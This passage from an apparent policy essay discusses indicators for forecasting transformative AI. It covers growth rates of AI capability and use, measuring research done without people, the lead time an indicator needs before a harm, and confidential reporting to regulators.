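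If the share of projects AI can do follows a logistic curve, its *r* is about 2.7 a year, and AI would be able to do half of them by early 2027. This estimate is based on only two data points, and some of the rise came from better supporting software for the agents. For the share of American work hours in which people use AI, *r* is about 0.3. The two figures measure different things, but together they show that ability is growing much faster than use. On the normal technology view, that gap should persist, while on the abnormal view, *r* for use should start to catch up once agents can finish most projects without help.

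Measuring the share of research done without people is not enough, because if AI did 90 percent of the work but people still limited the pace, both camps could claim to have been right. A second, better measure is whether progress accelerates while computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate. METR's work at Anthropic showed that this is hard to determine even with access to a company's internal data.

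### Early enough to act on

An indicator is useful for planning only if it appears early enough to leave time to respond before the harm. Suppose a harm will become irreversible in four years, and passing a law in response takes two. An indicator that appears after one year leaves enough time to pass the law. If it appears after three years, only one year remains, and the government can use only the powers it already has.

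The most convincing indicators tend to come last. A lasting jump in economic growth would settle much of the argument, but it would appear only after AI had changed how a large part of the economy works, and even then the official figures might not show it for a while. A fall in wages across many occupations would also be clear evidence, but it too would come late.

Research done without people should change before any of these, because on the abnormal view it causes the rest. However, measuring it reliably takes time. Even with about a year of recent data, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had a wide range. If AI made several years' worth of progress in six months, analysts who needed a year of data would not confirm it until six months after it had happened.

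A planner can act sooner on weaker evidence but will have more false alarms. That is reasonable for responses that impose little burden, such as asking a company for more information or sending in testers. A ban should wait for more evidence. In the example above, a second observation that is equally strong and independent of the first would raise the probability from 25 to 50 percent. But independent observations are hard to find, since the same new training method may raise scores on two benchmarks.

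Early indicators also need a baseline. If a government waits until progress has jumped to ask companies how much of their research is done by AI, it will have nothing to compare the answers with. Companies could report the figure every quarter from now on, along with the computing power they use for experiments. Much of that information is commercially sensitive, so they would probably be more willing to give it to regulators in confidence than to publish it.
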